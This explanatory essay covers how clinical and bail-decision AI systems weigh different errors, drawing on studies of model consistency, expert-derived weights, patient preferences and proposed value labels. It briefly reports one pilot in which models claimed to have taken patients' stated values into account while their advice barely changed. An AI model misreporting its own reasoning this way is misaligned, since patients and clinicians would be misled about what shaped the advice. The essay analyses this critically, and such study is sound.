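A hospital could also choose the weights without relying on the model to follow instructions. Suppose the hospital wants a ratio of 5, which means referring anyone with at least a 17 per cent risk. If its doctors review a sample of cases and find that patients given a 40 per cent probability by the model actually have a 17 per cent risk, the hospital can set the cut-off at 40 per cent. This works as long as the relationship between the model's figures and the real risks stays the same.

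### Dilemmas on which physicians disagree

Some medical choices remain difficult even when everyone agrees on the facts. For example, a psychiatric patient may want to go home when a doctor thinks a compulsory stay would be safer. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) presents ValuePrism, a test made up of 50 such dilemmas written with the help of a language model and reviewed by physicians. Each case offers two reasonable recommendations that favour different values, drawn from respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), doing good, avoiding harm, and justice.

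Twelve models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered each of 50 cases ten times, and 25 American physicians answered each case once. In 24 of the cases, neither recommendation had the support of more than 70 per cent of the physicians. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82 per cent of cases. Models were no more likely to vary their answers in the cases that divided physicians than in the others.

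The models' written explanations mentioned, on average, 86 per cent of the values at stake, counting both sides equally, so overlooking the other side doesn't explain this. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, the models still recommended one of the two options about 99 per cent of the time. Asking again with the same wording changed 3 per cent of answers, rewording the case changed fewer than 9 per cent, and reversing the values in the case changed 23 per cent.

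Each physician answered only once, though, and a single physician might be just as consistent as the model if asked ten times. The results show that a model doesn't reproduce the disagreement among physicians, but they don't establish that it is more consistent than any one of them.

### Matching the average or matching the spread

When physicians disagree, a single model's answers can't match both the majority view and the spread of opinion. Suppose 60 of 100 physicians would recommend palliative care for a patient, and 40 would recommend more treatment. A model that always recommends palliative care matches the majority, and matches a randomly chosen physician 60 per cent of the time. A model that recommends it at random in 60 per cent of conversations reproduces the spread, but matches a randomly chosen physician only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). It would also give identical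 patients different advice for no medical reason.

To compare priorities across all the cases, Chandak and colleagues estimated a weight for each of the four values. They scored each recommendation +1 if it promotes a value, −1 if it violates it and 0 otherwise. For each value, they subtracted the second recommendation's score from the first's and multiplied the difference by the value's weight. The sum of these four products is the log-odds of choosing the first recommendation.

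For example, suppose a compulsory stay does good and violates autonomy, while going home respects autonomy and is neutral on doing good. The stay then differs from going home by +1 on doing good and −2 on autonomy. With weights of 1.2 for doing good and 0.4 for autonomy, the log-odds are 1.2 − 0.8, or 0.4, which gives a 60 per cent chance of recommending the stay. The researchers then convert the weights into shares that add up to 100 per cent.

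The physicians as a group gave autonomy a 43.7 per cent share. Eight of the 12 models fell within the distance of the group's overall priorities that included 95 per cent of individual physicians. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro) gave autonomy only 6 to 13 per cent. So most models' priorities could plausibly be those of a physician, but patients who use the same model all get the same priorities, as if they had all seen the same physician.

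The models also differed from each other about as much as physicians did, though the sample was too small to be sure. A patient who consulted several models might therefore hear several views, but most people will probably use only one.

The physicians' range is probably too wide, because each physician made only 50 choices and the estimated weights are therefore noisy. For 14 of the 25, the researchers couldn't rule out that all four values had equal weight. A wider range makes it easier for a model to fall within it. The weights also depend on judgements about which values each recommendation promotes. When other physicians redid those judgements, the models closest to and furthest from the physician group stayed mostly the same, but the most important value changed for 6 of the 12 models.

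ValuePrism was also built without asking anyone for probabilities, so it can't be used to distinguish a physician who gives autonomy little weight from one who thinks the patient is more likely to come to harm at home.

### Who should get a kidney?

Earlier models showed the same lack of variation when compared with ordinary people. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek R1 choices that people had faced in earlier experiments. In one set of 14 choices, two patients who needed the only available kidney differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants. People went against the majority in 17.3 per cent of their choices, compared with 0.2 to 6.2 per cent for the models.

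The models' priorities also sometimes differed from the majority's. When only the number of dependants differed, Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer. In a second experiment, which replaced dependants with health, 289 people generally cared more about age than about drinking, but sometimes chose an older patient over a young heavy drinker in poor health. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Finite trade-offs can't be inferred from such answers, because no difference the researchers tested outweighed the favoured characteristic.

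When one patient was better on every count, more than 90 per cent of people typically made the same choice, and so did the models. But most models often chose the less popular option when people were divided. A test with only easy cases would not show this difference.

Dickerson and colleagues also trained smaller models on recorded human choices. They had 40 choices from each of 132 people, and used the first 30 for training and the last 10 for testing. The best model's accuracy rose from 58 to 77 per cent, about the same as that of a simple decision tree.

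When people could toss a coin instead of choosing a patient, training on their recorded decisions also taught the models to toss a coin more often, but not which choices people found hard. Over 60 per cent of the models' coin tosses were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models chose a patient in over 75 per cent of the cases where the person had tossed a coin.

### From test cases to real patients

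These tests give the model a finished description of each person. ValuePrism removed obvious third options and made it hard to defer, so that every answer would reveal a priority. In practice, a doctor might resolve the same dilemma by talking to the family or waiting a day. A real patient may also leave out the symptom that matters most, and whether a model asks about it could affect safety more than the relative weights it gives to different errors.

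A commercial service adds its own hidden instructions and safeguards to the underlying model. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues couldn't test the version of ChatGPT Health that had missed so many emergencies, because it was no longer publicly available and its instructions had never been made public. Anyone who wants to label a clinical AI system with its values would have to test the complete service and retest it after each update.

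Even then, people may not follow a model's recommendation. Bail judges often overrode their algorithms, and patients may ignore a model's advice or ask again until they get a different answer. Finding out how the advice affects patients' decisions would require records of real conversations, linked to what the patients did next and what happened to them. These records would bring back the problem of selective labels, because a patient reassured by a model's answer may never see a doctor, and so may have no recorded diagnosis.

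## Whether AI should copy the recorded weights, correct them or take them from elsewhere

An AI system that recommends treatment or detention has to weigh errors, and if its designers don't choose the weights, training will set them by default. OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, a predecessor of GPT-4, with the help of only about 40 contractors. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) say that with this kind of training, the question of which values a model contains becomes a question of whose values it contains.

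Designers could copy the weights they find in doctors' or judges' records. They could keep those weights but correct the doctors' or judges' predictions. Or they could get the weights from patients, officials or the public instead.

### Copying the experts

One argument for copying the recorded weights is that experts know things designers don't. A surgeon may have learned from hundreds of patients that a certain operation leaves people miserable in ways no study has measured. If surgeons consistently avoid the operation, a program that copies them will avoid it too, even if none of them can quantify the harm. Experts also have the authority to make value judgments. Chandak and colleagues note that society trusts clinicians with these judgments because professional ethics binds them, and that there is no similar basis for trusting an algorithm.

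A program that copies experts' decisions loses much of what makes the experts worth copying. If it is trained on case files, it lacks what the judge learned in court and can't reproduce the decisions that depended on it. If that information is valuable, the court has a reason to keep the judge rather than copy the judge's past decisions. A judge's authority is also hard to transfer to a program, because it depends on the judge's ability to hear objections, give reasons and answer to a higher court.

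What the program copies also matters. Suppose three equally skilled doctors judge risk correctly but start treating patients at risks of 10, 20 and 60 per cent. These thresholds imply cost ratios of 9, 4 and about 0.7.

| What the program copies | Treats from | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The most cautious doctor's weights | 10% | 9 |
| The doctors' most common decision for each patient | 20% | 4 |
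| The average of the three thresholds | 30% | 2.3 |
| The average of the three cost ratios | 18% | 4.6 |

A patient with a 19 per cent risk would get treatment under only two of these four versions. The doctors' records don't show which average is right.

A formula fitted to a doctor's past decisions averages out inconsistencies, such as treating one patient on Monday and sending an almost identical one home on Tuesday. This is probably why psychologists found that simple models of experts could do better than the experts, as the model of New York's bail judges did. But the formula also leaves out good reasons for making an exception. The most skilled judges in the mid-Atlantic city did better than the model that imitated them.

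Averaging can't remove mistakes that experts share. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) write D for what a person decides and D* for what they would decide after careful thought, with all the information they could reasonably have had. The error is D − D*. Someone who copies every decision assumes that this error is always zero, while someone who copies the usual decision in similar cases assumes only that the errors average out to zero. Even the weaker assumption fails for the New York judges who failed Rambachan's test. They tended to underreact to the difference between the riskiest and safest defendants, and averaging their decisions would preserve that tendency.

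Records also reflect the interests of whoever paid for the decisions. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, a summary of a 2026 proposal in the journal NEJM AI, describes a hypothetical 60-year-old man with lower back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns money from each scan recommends a scan, while an insurer's system recommends waiting. Doctors could defend either recommendation. But a program that learned from the hospital's records would copy the effect of its financial incentives, just as one trained on loan officers' decisions would copy the effect of their bonuses.

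Some thresholds may not reflect anyone's values. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) cites other philosophers who point out that people may choose a threshold out of convenience or inertia.

### Correcting the predictions

A designer who wants to correct the experts keeps their weights but replaces their estimates of risk with better ones drawn from data. If a doctor treats missing an illness as nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient, but often misjudges who is ill, the program estimates each patient's probability of illness more accurately and recommends treatment when it is above 10 per cent.

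Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, explain why ordinary training doesn't separate experts' judgment from their mistakes. Designers who want to automate the reading of X-rays usually train a program to predict what a radiologist will say, because the true diagnosis is rarely on record. (Even a biopsy result is often a pathologist's opinion.) They want the radiologist's expert judgment, which can differ from what the radiologist says at the end of a long shift, when studies suggest that errors may be up to 25 per cent more common than at the start. After several normal X-rays in a row, a radiologist may also feel that an abnormal one is due.

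Kleinberg and Mullainathan know of no medical program that accounts for fatigue, and say that designers typically don't collect the hours doctors worked. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because a program trained on a million readings by tired doctors will only become very good at predicting what tired doctors conclude.

An audit of Facebook suggests how researchers might detect such gaps. The program that ranks posts placed those by friends of another race lower, even though users said they valued them about as much as posts by friends of their own race. The program that suggests new friends, which learns from more deliberate choices, didn't show the same pattern. A hospital could similarly compare doctors' rushed decisions with ones they had time to think about.

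Correction works only if designers can tell weights from mistakes. The doctor who treats from a 10 per cent risk upward may consider a missed case 9 times as bad as a needless treatment, or may consider it 4 times as bad and mistake a 10 per cent risk for 20. Suppose 100 patients each have a true risk of 15 per cent. Treating them all produces 85 needless treatments, and treating none produces 15 missed cases. If a missed case is 9 times as bad, those 15 are as bad as 135 needless treatments, so the program should treat everyone. If it is 4 times as bad, they are as bad as 60, so the program should treat no one.

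If the true ratio is 4 and the designer assumes 9, the program will have accurate probabilities but still treat all 100 patients, repeating the doctor's mistake because the designer took it for a value. If the true ratio is 9 and the designer assumes 4, the program will override the doctor's values as if they were a mistake.

To separate the two, researchers need something besides the decisions. Ludwig and colleagues aim for the choice a person would make on their most considered judgment, which they call reflective equilibrium, a term from the philosopher John Rawls. They propose giving a small random sample of people more information and suggestions, since people already in reflective equilibrium should be less likely to change their choices. A stubborn doctor would also pass this test. But it could work well for the doctor in the example, who could learn that the patients' risk was really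 10 per cent and then say whether to keep treating them.

### Beating the expert without knowing what the expert wanted

Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, tries to avoid the problem by looking for weights that lead to decisions at least as good as an expert's on every measure. Inverse optimisation is usually used to find weights that make the expert's own decisions the best ones, or as close to the best as possible.

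Suppose a hospital could replace its doctors' way of choosing whom to scan for blood clots with one of three other plans:

| | Missed clots | Needless scans |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors now | 4 | 20 |
| Plan A | 1 | 40 |
| Plan B | 3 | 15 |
| Plan C | 7 | 5 |

Plan B makes fewer errors of both kinds than the doctors do, and it has the lowest weighted total of errors at any ratio of weights between 2.5 and 12.5. Kitaoka's method would allow any ratio in that range. The usual method, with weights that add up to 1, would give exactly 12.5, because that ratio makes the doctors' decisions look least bad. Plans A and B are equally good at 12.5, so a program might choose plan A and order twice as many needless scans as the doctors did.

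Kitaoka proves that if some weights work reliably, then weights that clearly beat the expert in all the recorded cases will probably work in new cases too. The bound on the chance of failure is roughly inversely proportional to the number of recorded cases. In five experiments, switching to the new objective improved results in 14 of 15 comparisons.

However, the inferred weights aren't evidence of what the expert values. Kitaoka proves that for one class of problems, equal weights always allow a best solution that matches or beats the expert, whatever the expert wanted. If the doctors in the example consider a missed clot 20 times as bad as a needless scan, they would prefer plan A, but the method would give them plan B, which would still be better than what they do now.

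Sometimes no suitable weights exist. If the doctors missed 5 clots and ordered 11 needless scans, none of the three plans would beat them on both measures. The method is also open to omitted payoff bias, because it covers only the recorded measures. If the doctors spare frail patients an exhausting trip to the scanner and nobody records this, plan B could look better on every recorded measure and still be worse for those patients.

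### Keeping probabilities and weights apart

Designers who know which weights they want must still decide when to apply them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) compares building the weights into a model's training with training it only to estimate probabilities and applying a threshold afterwards.

In theory, the two can lead to the same decisions. If the training counts a missed case four times as heavily as a false positive, a patient with a true risk of 20 per cent gets a score of 50 per cent:

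(4 × 0.2) / (4 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) = 0.5.

A cut-off of 50 per cent on this score is therefore the same as a threshold of 20 per cent on the true risk. In practice, designers also use techniques that limit a model's complexity, which pull the scores towards the middle. The model may then give nearly the same score to patients at 15 and 25 per cent, and changing the cut-off later can't separate them. Gans proves that, under certain conditions, training for probabilities alone is at least as good for every set of weights. The conditions don't always hold, and the result assumes that people can apply the right threshold. If they find that too difficult, a ready-made recommendation may serve them better.

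Philosophers of science had a similar argument in the 1950s. Richard Rudner held that how sure scientists need to be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be, so they can't avoid value judgments. Richard Jeffrey replied that they could report probabilities without accepting or rejecting hypotheses. A program that only reports probabilities leaves its users to supply the weights.

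### Asking patients

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* presents AI as an opportunity to state the values behind decisions, rather than leave them unspoken or let medical professionals choose them. In medicine, patients are the obvious people to ask. Software that estimates the chance of cancer from a mammogram could show the estimate to the woman and her doctor, or adjust its recommendation to her answers on a questionnaire, much as financial advisers ask clients how they feel about risk. If the chance of cancer is 10 per cent, a woman with a cost ratio of 20 should come back for a biopsy because her threshold is about 5 per cent, but a woman with a ratio of 4 should not because hers is 20 per cent. Software with a single built-in threshold would give both women the same recommendation, which would be wrong for one of them.

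One way medical researchers measure such values is the standard gamble. A person chooses between living some years in poor health for certain and taking a gamble, with probability p of living the same years in normal health and otherwise dying. The researcher varies p until the person has no preference. If that happens when p is 90 per cent, poor health has a utility of 0.9 on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for normal health.

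Suppose a woman's answers imply that a late diagnosis is 0.20 worse than an early one and needless treatment is 0.01 worse than none, a ratio of 20. If different wording raises her figure for needless treatment to 0.02, the ratio falls to 10 and the threshold rises from about 5 to 9 per cent. Yu, Healey and colleagues warn that answers depend on wording and context.

Some patients may not have settled preferences to measure. Bundorf and Polyakova (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Healthcare*, point out that doctors often help patients form them, and doubt that AI can easily take over this role. A program that gives expert advice imposes the experts' preferences. Recommending what similar patients chose relies on the assumption that those patients chose well, but Bundorf and Polyakova observe that nobody would need the advice if they had.

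Even when patients know what they want and say so, a language model may not change its advice much. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four models the same two cases with different statements from the patient, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. In every response, the models wrote that they had taken the patient's values into account. But their advice moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale of how aggressive the recommended treatment was, or 13 to 27 per cent of the largest possible shift. (Basu also gives 3 to 7 per cent, which doesn't match the other figures.) Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values first didn't help.

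This was a small pilot, and the models rated their own advice. It is also unclear how much the advice should have changed, because the same treatment may suit patients with different values. Still, a model's statement that it has considered someone's wishes is poor evidence that it gave them much weight.

Patients' values can't settle every case, because the decision may affect other people too. Yu, Healey and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy who is shorter than most boys his age and has no clear hormone deficiency. He might think a possible extra 2 centimetres of height are worth two years of daily growth hormone injections, while his doctor worries about rare side effects and his insurer doesn't want to pay. When the researchers told GPT-4 to take the view of the doctor, the insurer or the parents, it produced arguments for each view. The problem is even harder for courts, which can't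 let defendants decide how much their own missed court dates should count.

### Asking officials or the public

A court could get the weights from officials. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (Berk, Bleich and colleagues, 2018) has "stakeholders" set the relative weights of the two errors before training begins. Its forecasts of missed court dates treat a false positive as twice as bad as a false negative, which gives a cost ratio of 0.5 and a threshold of 67 per cent. Some of the New York judges' decisions implied a much higher ratio, of over 4.

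An explicit number is useful partly because readers can check it. One passage in Berk and colleagues' paper gives double weight to past defendants who missed court, which would lower the threshold to 33 per cent. A later passage correctly gives double weight to those who appeared. Readers can catch the error because the paper states the intended ratio.

But the ratio is only as legitimate as the process used to choose it. "Stakeholders" could mean judges, the police, crime victims or people who have spent time in jail, and these groups would probably choose different ratios. Berk and colleagues also build the ratio into the model during training, so a new administration that wanted a different ratio would have to retrain the model.

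A survey of the public would include more people. Suppose it found that most people consider being robbed five times as bad as spending a month in jail. A month in jail harms the person detained whether or not they would have robbed anyone. Detention therefore prevents more harm than it causes only if the risk of a robbery that month is above 1 in 5, a cost ratio of 4. If people considered the two equally bad, no risk would be high enough for detention to prevent more harm than it causes.

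But the survey alone doesn't determine the ratio. Someone who thinks that harm to a would-be robber shouldn't count would get a ratio of 5 and a threshold of 17 per cent from the same answers. People who have never been in jail may also be poor judges of what a month there is like. And as with patients, the wording of the questions could change the answers.

Another possible ratio comes from the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. This implies a cost ratio of 0.1 and a threshold of 91 per cent. Even the riskiest 1 per cent of New York's defendants had a predicted risk of 63 per cent, so a judge who applied Blackstone's ratio to missed court dates would release practically everyone. But Blackstone was writing about punishment for past crimes, and a few weeks in jail may do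 less harm than a wrongful conviction. Still, people awaiting trial also have a strong claim to protection, because no court has found them guilty.

A court can sometimes reduce errors without deciding how to weigh one kind against the other. Ludwig and colleagues report that 47 per cent of people who received a summons for a minor offence in New York City failed to appear. When researchers redesigned the form to make the time and place easy to find, failures fell by about 7 percentage points, which is an improvement however the two kinds of error are weighed.

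### Labelling the weights

The NEJM AI proposal calls for disclosing weights without requiring anyone to agree on them. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School led the work, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* Each clinical AI tool would come with a label called "Values In the Model" that describes how the tool behaves when values conflict.

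In one such case, a young woman is in hospital with heart complications from anorexia and refuses nutritional supplements. When asked whether to insert a feeding tube against her will, 47 per cent of clinicians gave more weight to her autonomy and 53 per cent to preventing imminent harm. Fourteen language models also disagreed with one another. The proposal is to build a large library of these cases, with answers from patients, clinicians, insurers and others. A model's label might then show that its answers usually match those of most insurers but not those of most patients.

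The label would help a hospital choose between products, but not decide which values it ought to prefer. It would be less help to a patient in an emergency department, who has to accept whatever the hospital bought. Developers might also train their models on the test cases, so the library would need regular updates.

One label per model may not be enough either. In Basu's pilot, GPT-5.2 rated its default advice 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case. The pilot had only one case of each kind, so the difference may reflect the particular patients rather than the two fields of medicine. Still, it shows why a label would need to cover many kinds of decision.

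### Which disagreements are worth keeping

Some disagreement among experts is just error. If one radiologist sees pneumonia and another overlooks it, an AI system has no reason to preserve the difference. The same goes for two loan officers who disagree because they have different bonus schemes.

Other disagreements could persist no matter how much evidence there is. Chandak and colleagues note that the four principles in their test, which include respecting a patient's wishes and avoiding harm, have no official ranking. Two careful doctors can therefore agree on all the facts and still give different advice.

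That makes both doctors reasonable, but it doesn't mean a patient's treatment should depend on which of them is on duty. Chandak and colleagues cite research finding that doctors' beliefs about appropriate treatment predict regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences do. If the doctors disagree about what works, some of them are wrong, and if they disagree about what matters, many patients' treatment reflects their doctors' values instead of their own. Differences between patients' values seem more worth preserving than differences between doctors' values. The case for preserving differences between judges in bail decisions is even weaker, since defendants can't choose their judge.

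Disagreement among experts protects people in one way. Suppose the right cost ratio for some disease is 10, but nobody knows this and doctors' ratios range from 2 to 20. Some patients get bad advice, but they can ask for a second opinion, and researchers can compare the results of cautious and less cautious doctors. If every hospital used the same AI system with a ratio of 3, all patients would get the same bad advice and researchers would have nothing to compare it with. Chandak and colleagues call this risk a deployment monoculture. They suggest consulting several models with different priorities, but add that choosing the models and deciding how to count their votes are also value judgments.

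A uniform weight has the advantage of giving two people with the same estimated risk the same decision, but this is fair only if errors would be equally bad for both. A month in jail does more damage to someone who looks after a sick parent than to someone with no dependants, and a uniform weight ignores this. Equal weights also shouldn't mean equal rates of treatment, since making all radiologists diagnose at the same rate can do harm when they differ in skill.

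Weights could also differ from place to place. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* describes Kohane's Human Values Project, which tests language models in settings that include the Indian countryside and Chinese and American cities. The project examines how well the models match each community's decisions and whether developers can adjust them to local values. A model that matched local decisions perfectly would also copy any local mistakes.

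Allowing exceptions for individuals brings back some of the discretion that a uniform weight removes. Someone has to decide whether caring for a parent or running a business counts, and a judge who can change the weight for each defendant could hide a prejudice that way. A court could limit this by publishing the accepted reasons for an exception and requiring judges to record which one they used. Researchers could then see when a judge claimed an exception based on values, and check whether that judge accepted the same reason from other defendants.
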